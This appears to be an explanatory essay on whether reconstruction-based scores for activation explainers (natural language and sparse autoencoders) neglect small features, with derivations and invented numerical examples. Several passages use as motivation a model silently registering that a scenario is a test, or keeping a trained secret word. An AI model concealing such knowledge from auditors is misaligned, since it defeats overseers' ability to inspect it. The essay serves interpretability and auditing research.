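# Reconstruction error as a proxy for importance: do explanations of a model's activations neglect small features?

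## How explanations of activations are scored by reconstruction

Several interpretability tools turn a language model's activations, the internal states it computes between input and output, into something a person can inspect. Researchers grade many of these tools by using a second component to rebuild the activation from the inspectable version. The squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original is the reconstruction error, and a lower error earns a better grade. A low error shows that the inspectable version preserved most of the activation, but not necessarily the parts that determine what the model does next, because a property can take up very little of an activation and still change the model's output.

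### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which is a few thousand numbers long in mid-sized models. Later layers have access to the text only through these activations, and the activation at one token can carry information from every token before it. For example, the activation at the last token of a letter might encode the letter's language and tone, its writer's likely occupation and the word that probably comes next.

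A list of $d$ numbers is also an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions, with a direction and a length. Most work on activations assumes that a model represents a property as a direction in this space, and that the activation extends further along the direction when the property is more strongly present. On that assumption an activation $h$ is approximately a sum,

$$h \approx s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + s_3 f_3 + \dots$$

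where each $f_i$ is a direction of length one and each $s_i$ is a strength. The properties are features, and the length of the part that one feature contributes is its magnitude. Single numbers in the list seldom correspond to single features. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, summarise as follows: a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and each position in the list takes part in a great many of them.

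Nobody can read such a list unaided, and a translation has practical uses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly announced one translation method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In the announcement's example from safety testing, a model may register that a scenario is a test without mentioning it, and someone who reads only the model's output would miss this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors commonly use this kind of translation before a model's release.

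### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an internal code. Copying would be trivial if the code had unlimited room, so the designer restricts it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by allowing only a few entries of the code to be active at once. When researchers train one on activations, it learns a long dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The course notes *Sparse Autoencoders* give the training objective as

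$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\|x_n-\hat{x}_n\|^2+\lambda\sum_k z_{nk}\|v_k\|\right]$$

Here $x_n$ is an activation, $\hat{x}_n$ its reconstruction, $v_k$ a direction in the dictionary and $z_{nk}$ the strength of that direction in that activation. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Neither term rewards a direction for being interpretable to people. Šekrst and Geld point out that a person or a language model supplies the meaning afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a direction is most active and naming it.

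### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE's dictionary is fixed once training ends, so its explanations cannot include a concept that the dictionary does not span. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary English instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and trained NLAs for three Claude models and several openly available ones. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study, the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The reconstructor never receives the original activation or the passage that the target model was reading, so any information it has about that particular activation must come from the text.

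The researchers run the target model on a passage and record the activation at one token and one layer, which for the Claude NLAs is about two thirds of the way through the network. They multiply the activation by a constant and insert it into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, in place of the vector for a word. The verbalizer, instructed to describe the vector's content in four or five snippets, samples a text token by token. The reconstructor, a shortened copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from, then reads this text inside its own short prompt. A learned linear map with an offset converts the reconstructor's state at the last token into the rebuilt activation.

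For an activation $h$ and a text $z$, the reward is minus the squared distance between the activation and what the reconstructor makes of the text:

$$r(h,z) = -\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also passed this reward through a logarithm, which changes how much errors of different sizes count.) The two halves learn from the same quantity by different means. For the reconstructor the task is ordinary regression, with texts as inputs and original activations as targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because its influence on the error runs entirely through which words it happens to sample. It therefore writes several texts for the same activation, and the training step raises the probability of the texts that led to the closest reconstructions. When Bazzani and Mossing rebuilt the recipe on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model,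 they sampled eight texts for each of 256 activations at every iteration and ran 500 iterations.

Nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly judge whether a description of it is right. Explanations are therefore scored using a second model. Anthropic writes, "We consider an explanation to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction." For an NLA, reconstruction error is both the score and the training signal, so anything it fails to measure can affect what the verbalizer learns to write.

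### The warm start and the KL penalty

The reward does not require English, so gibberish would earn the full reward if the reconstructor could decode it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran early experiments without a careful initialisation, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction score went up. They use two methods to keep the text readable.

The verbalizer and reconstructor first go through a warm start, a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The researchers cut documents off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to there. The prompt asked Claude to name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, ordered by importance, with the last item describing the very end of the passage. One sample passage, about a political purge in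 sixteenth-century Korea, breaks off in the middle of a chronicle's title. Claude's summary covers the dated historical narrative, the formal register and the habit of quoting dialogue, and ends with the need to complete the title. The verbalizer then learned to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries.

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write fluent English and also influences which features it mentions at first. Those features come from Claude's guesses, based on the text alone, about what helps to predict the next words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Bazzani and Mossing asked a different Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, for only two or three features, so their NLAs began with a narrower list.

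The other device is a penalty during reinforcement learning based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token with those it would have given right after the warm start. If the verbalizer drifts towards a private code, the penalty offsets what it gains on reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing weighted the penalty at 0.01. The penalty measures how far the writing has moved from its starting point, but doesn't test whether a statement is true or whether the list is complete. If the summaries from the warm start tend to leave out some kind of information, the penalty if anything slightly discourages the verbalizer from starting to mention it.

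### Unit length and the cosine

Activations differ a good deal in length. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to describe how a model changes under further training. They note that activation lengths vary across models, token positions and retrained versions of one model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rare activations in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, that were much longer than the rest. At the same proportional accuracy, squared error grows with the square of the length, so an activation ten times as long as another contributes a hundred times the error. SAEs have the same problem. The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that activations in deeper layers are longer than those in shallower ones, and that the longer activations dominate the loss.

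The NLA recipe avoids this by scaling every activation to length one before computing the error. The squared distance then reduces to something simpler. For an activation $h$ and a rebuilt version $\hat{h}$, both of length one,

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2=\|h\|^2+\|\hat{h}\|^2-2\,h\cdot\hat{h}=2-2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The first two terms are each equal to one, and the dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of their angle. The error is 0 when the rebuilt vector points the same way as the original, 2 when it is perpendicular and 4 when it points the opposite way. Blasi Núñez and colleagues write the reward in exactly this form, as $-2(1-\cos\theta)$. (They scale vectors to length $\sqrt{d}$ and divide the squared distance by $d$, which gives the same number.)

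So the score depends only on the angle. Because of the scaling, an NLA gets no credit for conveying an activation's length. If the target model stores information in the length, losing that information does not affect the score.

### Fraction of variance explained

An average error of, say, 0.16 is hard to judge by itself. Suppose that all the activations of some model point in roughly the same direction. Someone who ignored the input and always guessed that common direction would get a low error without having explained anything. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of a constant guess:

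$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means the same error as always predicting the mean, and a negative value means a larger error than that. Work on SAEs uses the same baseline. For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* divides the reconstruction error by the error from always predicting the mean, which gives one minus the FVE.

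For activations of length one, the denominator equals $1-\|\bar{h}\|^2$, so the same reconstruction error gives different FVEs depending on the length of the mean activation. For example, an NLA might have an average error of 0.16 (an average cosine of 0.92). If the mean activation has length 0.6, always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.64, and the NLA's FVE is 0.75. If the mean has length 0.8, always guessing it gives an error of 0.36, and the NLA's FVE is only 0.56. These lengths are invented for illustration, but real FVEs are also relative to the spread of one model's activations on one collection of texts.

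Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training for the NLAs they evaluated. The score grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor. Their NLA for Gemma-3-27B went from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the developer kitft reports 0.752 for a released NLA on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, measured on the mix of data used in training. Even the highest of these scores leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and FVE doesn't show what that fifth contains.

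FVE also needs care when compared between models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests of informativeness that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran. They warn that differences between the target models make this result hard to interpret.

### What "small" can mean

The usual worry about reconstruction scores is that they neglect small things. "Small" can describe an activation's length, a feature's contribution to one activation, or a feature's behavior across a collection of texts.

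Some activations are short compared with others. Without rescaling, their errors hardly count next to those of long activations, and this affects everything in them equally. Scaling all activations to unit length removes this problem.

A feature can also account for a small share of one activation's squared length. For example, if an activation of length one contains a feature of magnitude 0.1 at right angles to everything else, the feature's share is 0.1 squared, or 1%. A reconstruction that lacks this feature but gets everything else right has a cosine of about 0.995 with the original and an error of about 0.01. Unit scaling doesn't change the feature's share, because it multiplies every component of the activation by the same factor.

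Mentioning features that vary little or seldom appear across the data also does little to improve the score, with or without unit scaling. A feature that is present at the same strength in every activation is part of the mean, so the reconstructor can learn to supply it without any mention in the text. Supplying it does not raise the FVE, because the constant guess contains it too. If a rare feature occurs in one activation out of ten thousand and has a share of 20% there, an NLA that always misses it adds only about 0.00002 to the average error, although it gets that one activation badly wrong.

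A feature's share and its rarity can vary separately. For example, a feature that marks a scenario as a test could be faint but present at thousands of tokens, or strong at a handful of tokens and absent elsewhere. A verbalizer might omit it in both cases, but the reasons and remedies would differ. More training data with test scenarios might help with the rare feature but not with the faint one.

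### From most of the vector to what matters

A high score shows that the text, combined with what the reconstructor has learned, contains enough information to produce a vector close in direction to the original. Šekrst and Geld argue that it does not show that the description is true, since a sentence can single out an activation while describing it wrongly. Omission is a separate problem that would remain even if every explanation were accurate.

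Explanations are short, so they have to leave things out. The texts in the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run to fewer than 500 tokens, and Bazzani and Mossing capped theirs at 150. The more a phrase reduces the angle between the original and rebuilt vectors, the more it raises the reward. But the target model's later layers may respond strongly to a direction in which the activation has only a small component. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that long training may replace information that contributes little to reconstruction with information that contributes more but is less useful to an auditor. This is one of several explanations they offer for scores that fell late in training.

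There is a reasonable case for using reconstruction as a proxy for importance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became more informative on their tests as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. Models may also compute mostly with large features, in which case an explanation that recovers most of the activation vector would recover most of what matters, with a few exceptions. Whether this holds depends on how heavily the reward discounts small features and how often those features have large effects on behaviour.

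## Why a squared-error reward favours large features

The formula for the reward already determines how heavily it discounts a small feature, whatever the quality of the training.

### What a feature can earn

Suppose that an activation is the mean activation plus a contribution from each of several features, and that the features' directions have length one and stand at right angles to each other:

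$$h=\bar{h}+\sum_i s_i f_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ relative to its average, so its mean is zero. Its variance is $\sigma_i^2$. The reconstructor reads a text $z$ and in effect guesses every strength. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared errors of the guesses simply add up:

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2=\sum_i (s_i-\hat{s}_i)^2$$

*Lossy compression theory*, from the Stanford Data Compression Class course notes, explains that switching to another set of perpendicular unit axes leaves squared distances unchanged. Adding up the squared error feature by feature therefore gives the same total as adding it up number by number.

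Under squared error, the best guess for $s_i$ is its average over all the activations that could have produced the same text. Regression pushes the reconstructor towards that guess. The average error of an ideal reconstructor is then the variance that remains in each feature once the text is known:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(s_i\mid z)\right]$$

If the text carries no information about feature $i$, its term is the full $\sigma_i^2$. If the text conveys the strength exactly, the term is zero. So describing feature $i$ can lower the error by at most $\sigma_i^2$, and it can raise the FVE by at most $\sigma_i^2$ divided by the sum of all the variances. The feature's effect on the model's output appears nowhere in this. Two features of equal variance can earn the same reward even if removing one of them changes the model's answer and removing the other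 changes nothing. (This is an inference from the definition of the reward, not a result that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report.)

If activations are scaled to unit length, the lowest possible error for a text depends on $m$, the average of all the activations that share that text. This error is $1-\|m\|^2$ if the reconstructor may output a vector of any length, and $2-2\|m\|$ if its output must also have length one. Both fall as $\|m\|$ grows, so a text that specifies more of the activation still scores better in either case.

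*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) makes a similar theoretical point about autoencoders in general, which learn by rebuilding their whole input. The simplest autoencoder, with a single linear unit, learns the direction in which the data vary most. Because this kind of training "rewards total variance", the network may preserve a very noisy coordinate even when the noise is unrelated to the structure in the rest of the data. Some real activations have a dominant direction, and it can use up much of an SAE's capacity, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports.

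If a feature has strength $a$ in a fraction $p$ of activations and is absent from the rest, its variance is $p(1-p)a^2$. A feature of magnitude 0.1 that appears in half of all activations therefore has a variance of 0.0025, almost the same as a feature of magnitude 0.5 that appears in one activation out of a hundred. But the verbalizer writes a new text for each activation, so the reward for mentioning a feature depends on how much the mention reduces the error in that activation. If the text gives no hint of the feature, the reconstructor's best guess for its strength is $pa$, so mentioning it when it is present removes an error of $(1-p)^2a^2$. This is about 0.245 for the rare feature and 0.0025 for the common, faint one. When the rare feature does appear, mentioning it reduces the error about a hundred times as much, so the verbalizer should easily favour including it, though it has few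 chances to learn to do so. The faint feature appears often, but mentioning it adds almost nothing to the reward each time.

### A limited description leaves features out entirely

A small feature might still get a short mention if describing it cost nothing. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, covers the case where description is limited. It gives the best way to spend a fixed number of bits when the aim is a low error. In the simplest case the strengths are independent of each other and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The textbook page TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* gives the lowest error that $R$ bits can achieve for one such strength:

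$$D=\sigma^2\cdot 2^{-2R}$$

Each additional bit cuts a feature's remaining error $D$ to a quarter. The error therefore falls at a rate of $2\ln 2\cdot D$ per bit, which is proportional to $D$. So the next fraction of a bit should always go to the feature with the most remaining error.

At first all the bits go to the largest feature, until its remaining error has come down to the variance of the next largest. From then on these two features share the bits equally until both errors reach the variance of the next one, and so on. When the bits run out, every feature that received any has the same remaining error, $\gamma$. A feature whose variance is below $\gamma$ received none:

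$$D_i=\min(\gamma,\sigma_i^2),\qquad R_i=\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\gamma}\right)$$

Information theorists call this reverse water-filling, with $\gamma$ as the water level. Lecture slides from Linköping University derive the same allocation with a Lagrange multiplier and say "No bits are used" for components with a variance below the level. A small feature below the level therefore gets no description at all, rather than a proportionally smaller share.

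An invented activation has three features: the topic of the text (variance 16), its tone (variance 4), and whether the model registers the passage as a test (variance 1). The description may use 3 bits. Using one bit for the topic reduces its error from 16 to 4, equal to the tone's. Using one more bit each for topic and tone reduces both errors to 1. The total error is then 3 out of 21, so the FVE is 0.86, but the description contains nothing about the test.

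Now suppose that an error in the test feature matters 100 times as much to the model's output as an equal error in either of the other two. We then minimize $\sum_i w_i D_i$, with weights of 1, 1 and 100. The method is the same, except that we multiply each variance by its weight, which gives 16 for the topic, 4 for the tone and 100 for the test. The test feature is now the largest, so it gets the first 1.32 bits. It shares the rest with the topic until both have a weighted error of 5. The tone gets no bits because its weighted variance of 4 is already below that level.

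| | Bits for topic | Bits for tone | Bits for test | Squared error | FVE | Importance-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split for reconstruction | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.86 | 102 |
| Best split for importance | 0.84 | 0 | 2.16 | 9.05 | 0.57 | 14 |

With no description, the importance-weighted error would be 120. The description with an FVE of 0.86 removes 15% of that error, and the one with an FVE of 0.57 removes 88%. Choosing by FVE would therefore favour the description that is much worse at preserving what drives the output.

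The factor of 100 is invented, and the size of the gap depends on it. In general, a feature belongs in an importance-weighted description when $w_i\sigma_i^2$ is above the water level, whereas the criterion for reconstruction uses only $\sigma_i^2$. The two criteria agree if all features have about the same weight, or if large features also tend to have large weights. Whether either condition holds in real models would have to be measured.

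### The same cutoff in trained networks

The all-or-nothing pattern also occurs outside Gaussian distributions and ideal coders. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network to compress 32 features into 8 numbers and reconstruct them. Each feature was zero 95% of the time. The training loss multiplied each feature's squared error by a fixed importance, which fell by 10% from one feature to the next. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well, although nothing in the set-up specified how many to drop. The cutoff was at roughly a tenth of the highest importance.

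All of Bal's features had the same distribution, so the importance weights alone determined which ones the network kept. A network trained on squared error will therefore keep the more important features if its designer weights the loss by importance. An NLA's reward has no such weights. However, Bal's network is a toy with a numerical bottleneck, and a text bottleneck may behave differently.

For SAEs, the cutoff follows from the training objective. If the directions in the dictionary have length one and are perpendicular, the objective splits into a separate term for each feature, $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$, where $s$ is the true strength and $z$ is the strength that the SAE assigns. The best $z$ is $s-\lambda/2$ if $s$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. So the SAE drops every feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ and understates every other feature by $\lambda/2$, an error called shrinkage.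 Some SAEs avoid shrinkage by replacing the penalty $\lambda z$ with a fixed number $k$ of active directions. Under the same assumptions, such an SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features and drops the rest.

### From bits to words

Treating features as independent Gaussians and bits as divisible idealizes what a verbalizer does. Most features are probably absent from most activations, many of them occur together, and a verbalizer can't write exactly 0.84 bits about a topic.

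The Gaussian assumption is at least conservative. The Stanford Data Compression Class notes recommend it as a reasonable worst case when only averages, variances and correlations are known. The slides from Linköping University give the corresponding bound, that no other distribution needs more bits than the Gaussian for a given variance and error. A feature that is usually absent adds very few bits on average, because most texts need not mention it. When it does appear, the text has to single it out from everything else that might have been there. For a feature that occurs once in a thousand activations, this takes about 10 bits ($\log_2 1000$), which is a few words.

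This suggests that a similar threshold applies to text, though this is again an inference that no experiment here supports. The verbalizer has a limited number of tokens and many phrases it could use, so the best text under the reward contains the phrases that reduce the error most per token. Because a phrase is either in the text or not, the fine division of bits between features does not carry over to text, but features whose phrases fall below the cutoff still go unmentioned.

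### Is there spare room in the text?

If the text had room for every feature, none would be dropped. In the invented example, a text with 6 bits instead of 3 would use 3 for the topic, 2 for the tone and 1 for the test. The FVE would rise to 0.96, and the text would mention the test. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can write up to about 500 tokens, and the reward formula does not penalise length below that cap. That seems like a lot of room for the handful of features in a typical summary.

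One reason for doubt is that words convey exact strengths poorly. The reconstructor can infer from a phrase like "formal academic tone" that a feature is present and fairly strong, but not how far the activation extends along it. A large feature can therefore have more error left after it is mentioned than a small feature had to begin with. If naming the topic in the example reduces its error from 16 to 2, a second phrase that halves the remaining error gains 1, as much as a perfect description of the test feature would. So the verbalizer can keep improving its score by adding detail about features it has already mentioned.

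Examples from published NLAs are consistent with this. Bazzani and Mossing print their baseline NLA's explanation for a notice about a Korean language programme. The notice breaks off after "raise awareness of", and the explanation's last paragraph quotes four variants of that phrase. None matches exactly, but together they presumably help the reconstructor locate the activation.

In the same paper, Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that reads the activations of 12 consecutive tokens and reconstructs the last one. It copied long stretches of the passage into its explanations, averaging 11.2 consecutive tokens against 2.8 for the baseline. To find out how much copying could contribute, they trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the passage, without any explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, so those 12 tokens are enough to get most of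 the score. Anything else in the activation, such as the subject of the whole document or a conclusion the model has drawn from it, can account for at most the remaining 0.36 of the variance, and the NLA recovered less than half of that.

An FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. That fifth could come from missing twenty features that each account for 1% of the total variance, from missing two hundred that each account for 0.1%, or entirely from imprecision about large features.

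Work on a related method suggests that an explanation can identify an activation yet omit information it contains. Chalnev independently developed a similar verbalizer and reconstructor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations from Chalnev's system picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations, classified the same activations better than the system did. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 requires only about 10 bits of information, so success at this task is weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

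### Small features that the reconstructor can guess

The derivation assumed that features are independent, but many occur together. If a small feature has a correlation of $\rho$ with a large one that the text describes, the reconstructor can recover a fraction $\rho^2$ of the small feature's variance even if the text doesn't mention it. For $\rho = 0.9$, that is 81%.

When the reconstructor infers an unnamed feature from its correlation with another, the reconstruction and its score improve, but the explanation is no more complete. The reward for naming the feature also falls to 19% of what it was. A reader who knows the correlation could infer the feature too, but the reader has not seen the many thousands of activations that the reconstructor has.

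The reward does favour mentioning a feature whose value departs from what the rest of the text suggests, and such surprises are often what an auditor is looking for. Suppose that a feature that registers a test has strength $a$ in 90% of the passages that a verbalizer would describe as contrived scenarios, and zero in the rest. Given such a description, the reconstructor's best guess for the feature's strength is $0.9a$. Saying that the feature is present removes an error of only $0.01a^2$, while saying that it is absent removes $0.81a^2$, which is 81 times as much. But both amounts are still proportional to $a^2$, so if the feature is faint enough, even a surprising value won't be worth the words needed to mention it.

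### Features that overlap

If features are in superposition, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Errors in different features then interact, so the total squared error is no longer the sum of each feature's squared error. The standard solution is to rotate the axes until the components of the data are uncorrelated, then apply reverse water-filling to the variances along the new axes, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. A new axis need not correspond to any one feature.

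A squared-error reward can help small features that have similar directions. Take ten independent features, each with a variance of 1, and a cosine of 0.3 between any two of their directions. Their combined variance is 3.7 ($1+9\times0.3$) along the shared direction and 0.7 along each of the nine remaining axes. With a water level of 1, as in the example above, the explanation describes the shared direction but not the differences between the features. It would give the general theme without identifying which feature was present.

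A bias towards large features would look something like the pattern Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they checked claims about the input text: statements about broad themes were more often correct than statements about specific details. That pattern could have other causes, since themes are easier to guess and last over many tokens. Overlap between features can also make an explanation more likely to omit a small one. If the explanation already describes a feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the small feature's, the reconstructor can make up for most of the missing part by overstating the feature that is described.

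### Reward differences and sampling noise

Even when mentioning a small feature would raise the reward, the verbalizer has to discover this from samples. For the openly available models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares the rewards of the texts sampled for one activation. These texts differ in many ways at once, so one that mentions a small feature but words the topic slightly worse may well get a lower reward than one that omits the feature.

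Bazzani and Mossing's paper gives a rough idea of the scale of this noise. In a short final phase of training, they added a second reward for factual accuracy. A language model graded each text from 1 to 9, and the grade could move the reward up or down by at most 0.0213, a limit chosen so that the grade would account for about half of the variance in the total reward. So the reconstruction reward typically varied by no more than about 0.02 from text to text, and probably by about 0.01 if the grades usually differed by a point or two. This assumes that they compute errors on unit-length activations, as the recipe they follow does. Fully conveying a feature with a 1% share of the activation improves the reward by about 0.01, which is comparable to the noise. For a feature with a 0.1% share, the improvement is about a tenth of the noise.

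Suppose that four of the eight texts in a group mention the feature and four do not. If the mention improves the reward by as much as the reward typically varies between texts, two such groups are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. If it improves the reward by a tenth of that, about 200 groups are needed. The number of groups needed is inversely proportional to the square of the improvement, and the improvement is proportional to the square of the feature's magnitude. Halving the magnitude therefore multiplies the number of groups needed by sixteen.

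Their baseline run had 128,000 groups in total, so a faint feature could be learned if it appeared in a large fraction of activations. A feature that appears in one activation out of ten thousand would have only about 13 groups. A group is also informative only if some of its texts mention the feature and others don't. If the verbalizer never mentions a certain kind of feature after the warm start, no group provides evidence that it should. The KL penalty makes it even harder for the verbalizer to start mentioning that kind of feature.

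Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and measured how much the reconstruction error changed. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the trend was noisy for individual texts, and they conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any particular claim. If the error barely distinguishes a true claim from a false one, it should be no better at showing whether the text mentions a faint feature.

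GRPO may partly offset this preference for large features because it normalizes rewards within each group, so only differences relative to the group's own spread matter. Once the verbalizer reliably describes the large features, its texts for one activation differ less in reward, and the remaining differences count for more. The verbalizer might therefore learn to describe small features late in training. Bazzani and Mossing found that, for most of the 500 iterations, their NLAs kept improving at revealing a secret word that the target model had learned to keep and at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. They suggest that further optimization of the same reward could bring more such gains. Scores on some of their other tests fell over the same period, so late improvement on small features is possible but not dependable.

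### The logarithm in the reward

The logarithm that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied to the reward appears to help small features. If the reward is minus the natural logarithm of the error, a fixed reduction in error adds more to the reward when less error is left. Reducing the error from 0.40 to 0.39 adds about 0.025, and reducing it from 0.10 to 0.09 adds about 0.105. Describing a feature with a 1% share would thus add about four times as much when the text already describes the activation well.

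Most of this advantage disappears in training, though. For any one activation, the logarithm leaves the ranking of the texts unchanged, because a lower error always means a higher reward. When all the texts in a group have similar errors, the logarithm multiplies the differences between them by nearly the same factor, which normalizing within the group cancels. The logarithm's remaining effect is to slightly stretch the differences among the best texts.

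The researchers introduced the logarithm for a different reason, to compress the very large errors that came from Gemma-3-27B's rare, unusually long activations. Unit scaling now handles those, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the logarithm no longer serves its original purpose.

They also suggest that removing the logarithm may be an improvement. In informal experiments without it, training converged more slowly and the NLAs did slightly worse on tests involving the target model's written reasoning, but their explanations scored substantially higher for writing quality and coherence at the same FVE. Removing the logarithm would make little difference to which features are worth mentioning, because describing a feature would still be rewarded only for the squared error it removes.

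## What sparse autoencoders drop, and how the score hides it

An SAE's code is a list of numbers, so what falls below its cutoff is easier to check than what a paragraph of text leaves out. SAEs are also older than NLAs, so researchers have had more time to find where their scores are misleading.

### The cutoff in the L1 penalty

Researchers call the SAE objective's penalty on strengths an L1 penalty. It creates the cutoff at $\lambda/2$ from the previous section, and the slope of a single feature's cost shows why. For a true strength $s$ and an assigned strength $z$, the slope is

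$$\frac{d}{dz}\left[(s-z)^2+\lambda z\right]=-2(s-z)+\lambda$$

At $z=0$ the slope of the loss is $\lambda-2s$. If $s$ is below $\lambda/2$, the slope is positive, so any positive $z$ adds more penalty than it removes error, and the loss is lowest at $z=0$. If $s$ is above $\lambda/2$, the loss falls until $z=s-\lambda/2$ and rises after that.

Suppose an activation has length one and $\lambda$ is 0.2. A feature of magnitude 0.5 then gets a strength of 0.4, one of magnitude 0.12 gets 0.02, and one of magnitude 0.09 is dropped. The cutoff is a magnitude of 0.1, or 1% of the activation's squared length. Every feature that the SAE records leaves an error of $(\lambda/2)^2=0.01$, and every feature that it drops leaves at most that much. Understating a strong feature therefore adds at least as much error as losing a faint one entirely, and the total error does not show how much came from each.

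The cutoff is also an absolute magnitude, so if the activations keep their natural lengths, a feature that makes up the same share of each activation can be kept in a long one but dropped from a short one.

The derivation does not depend on how often a feature occurs, because the error and the penalty both arise only when the feature is present. In SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations in all but one layer. Rescaling each dictionary direction afterwards, without the penalty, increased the weak directions most, as the derivation implies. It also increased frequently active directions more than rare ones, which the derivation does not predict. This may be partly because the directions in a real dictionary overlap.

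*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues) finds that when features are in superposition, a standard SAE recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse, meaning each is almost always absent. Otherwise recovered features shrink, sometimes so unevenly that a different feature comes out strongest, and some vanish. The paper's remedy is to weight the reconstruction error, with weights near one for positions in the activation that mostly reflect a single feature and smaller weights for positions that mix many. The weights do not measure how much the model uses each position.

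### Keeping only the strongest k

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a limit of $k$ active directions, called TopK. The cutoff is then the strength of the $k$-th strongest direction, so it changes from one activation to the next. A feature of magnitude 0.1 might be kept in a simple activation but dropped from one where forty other features are stronger. Gao and colleagues list the fixed $k$ as a limitation. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some activations can use more directions than others.

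The share of the L1 penalty's error that comes from shrinkage can be measured by freezing the dictionary and the set of active directions, then searching for the strengths that give the lowest error. This tended to raise the strengths in SAEs with an L1 penalty, while in TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and had no consistent sign. Refitting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the two kinds of SAE, which suggests that the L1 SAEs had also selected worse sets of directions.

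Some of what a cutoff removes is probably not worth keeping. Gao and colleagues found that simple token patterns accounted for more than 1.5 times as large a share of a direction's activations in TopK SAEs as in L1 SAEs, with only slightly lower precision. They take this as evidence that TopK SAEs have fewer spurious activations. But weak activations can come from faint features or from interference between overlapping directions, and a cutoff on strength removes both.

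### The part that no dictionary has explained

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of SAEs of many sizes, the curves fit much better with a constant term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. For GPT-4 with 64 active directions, the fitted floor is about 0.19, so on that curve even an enormous dictionary would leave about 19% of the variance unexplained. The floor applies only to the range of sizes that the curve describes, because an SAE of unlimited size could assign one direction to every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

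Gao and colleagues were initially unsure why there should be a floor. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the remainder in *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* (2025). According to Delisle and Tan's summary of that work in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict much of an SAE's error.

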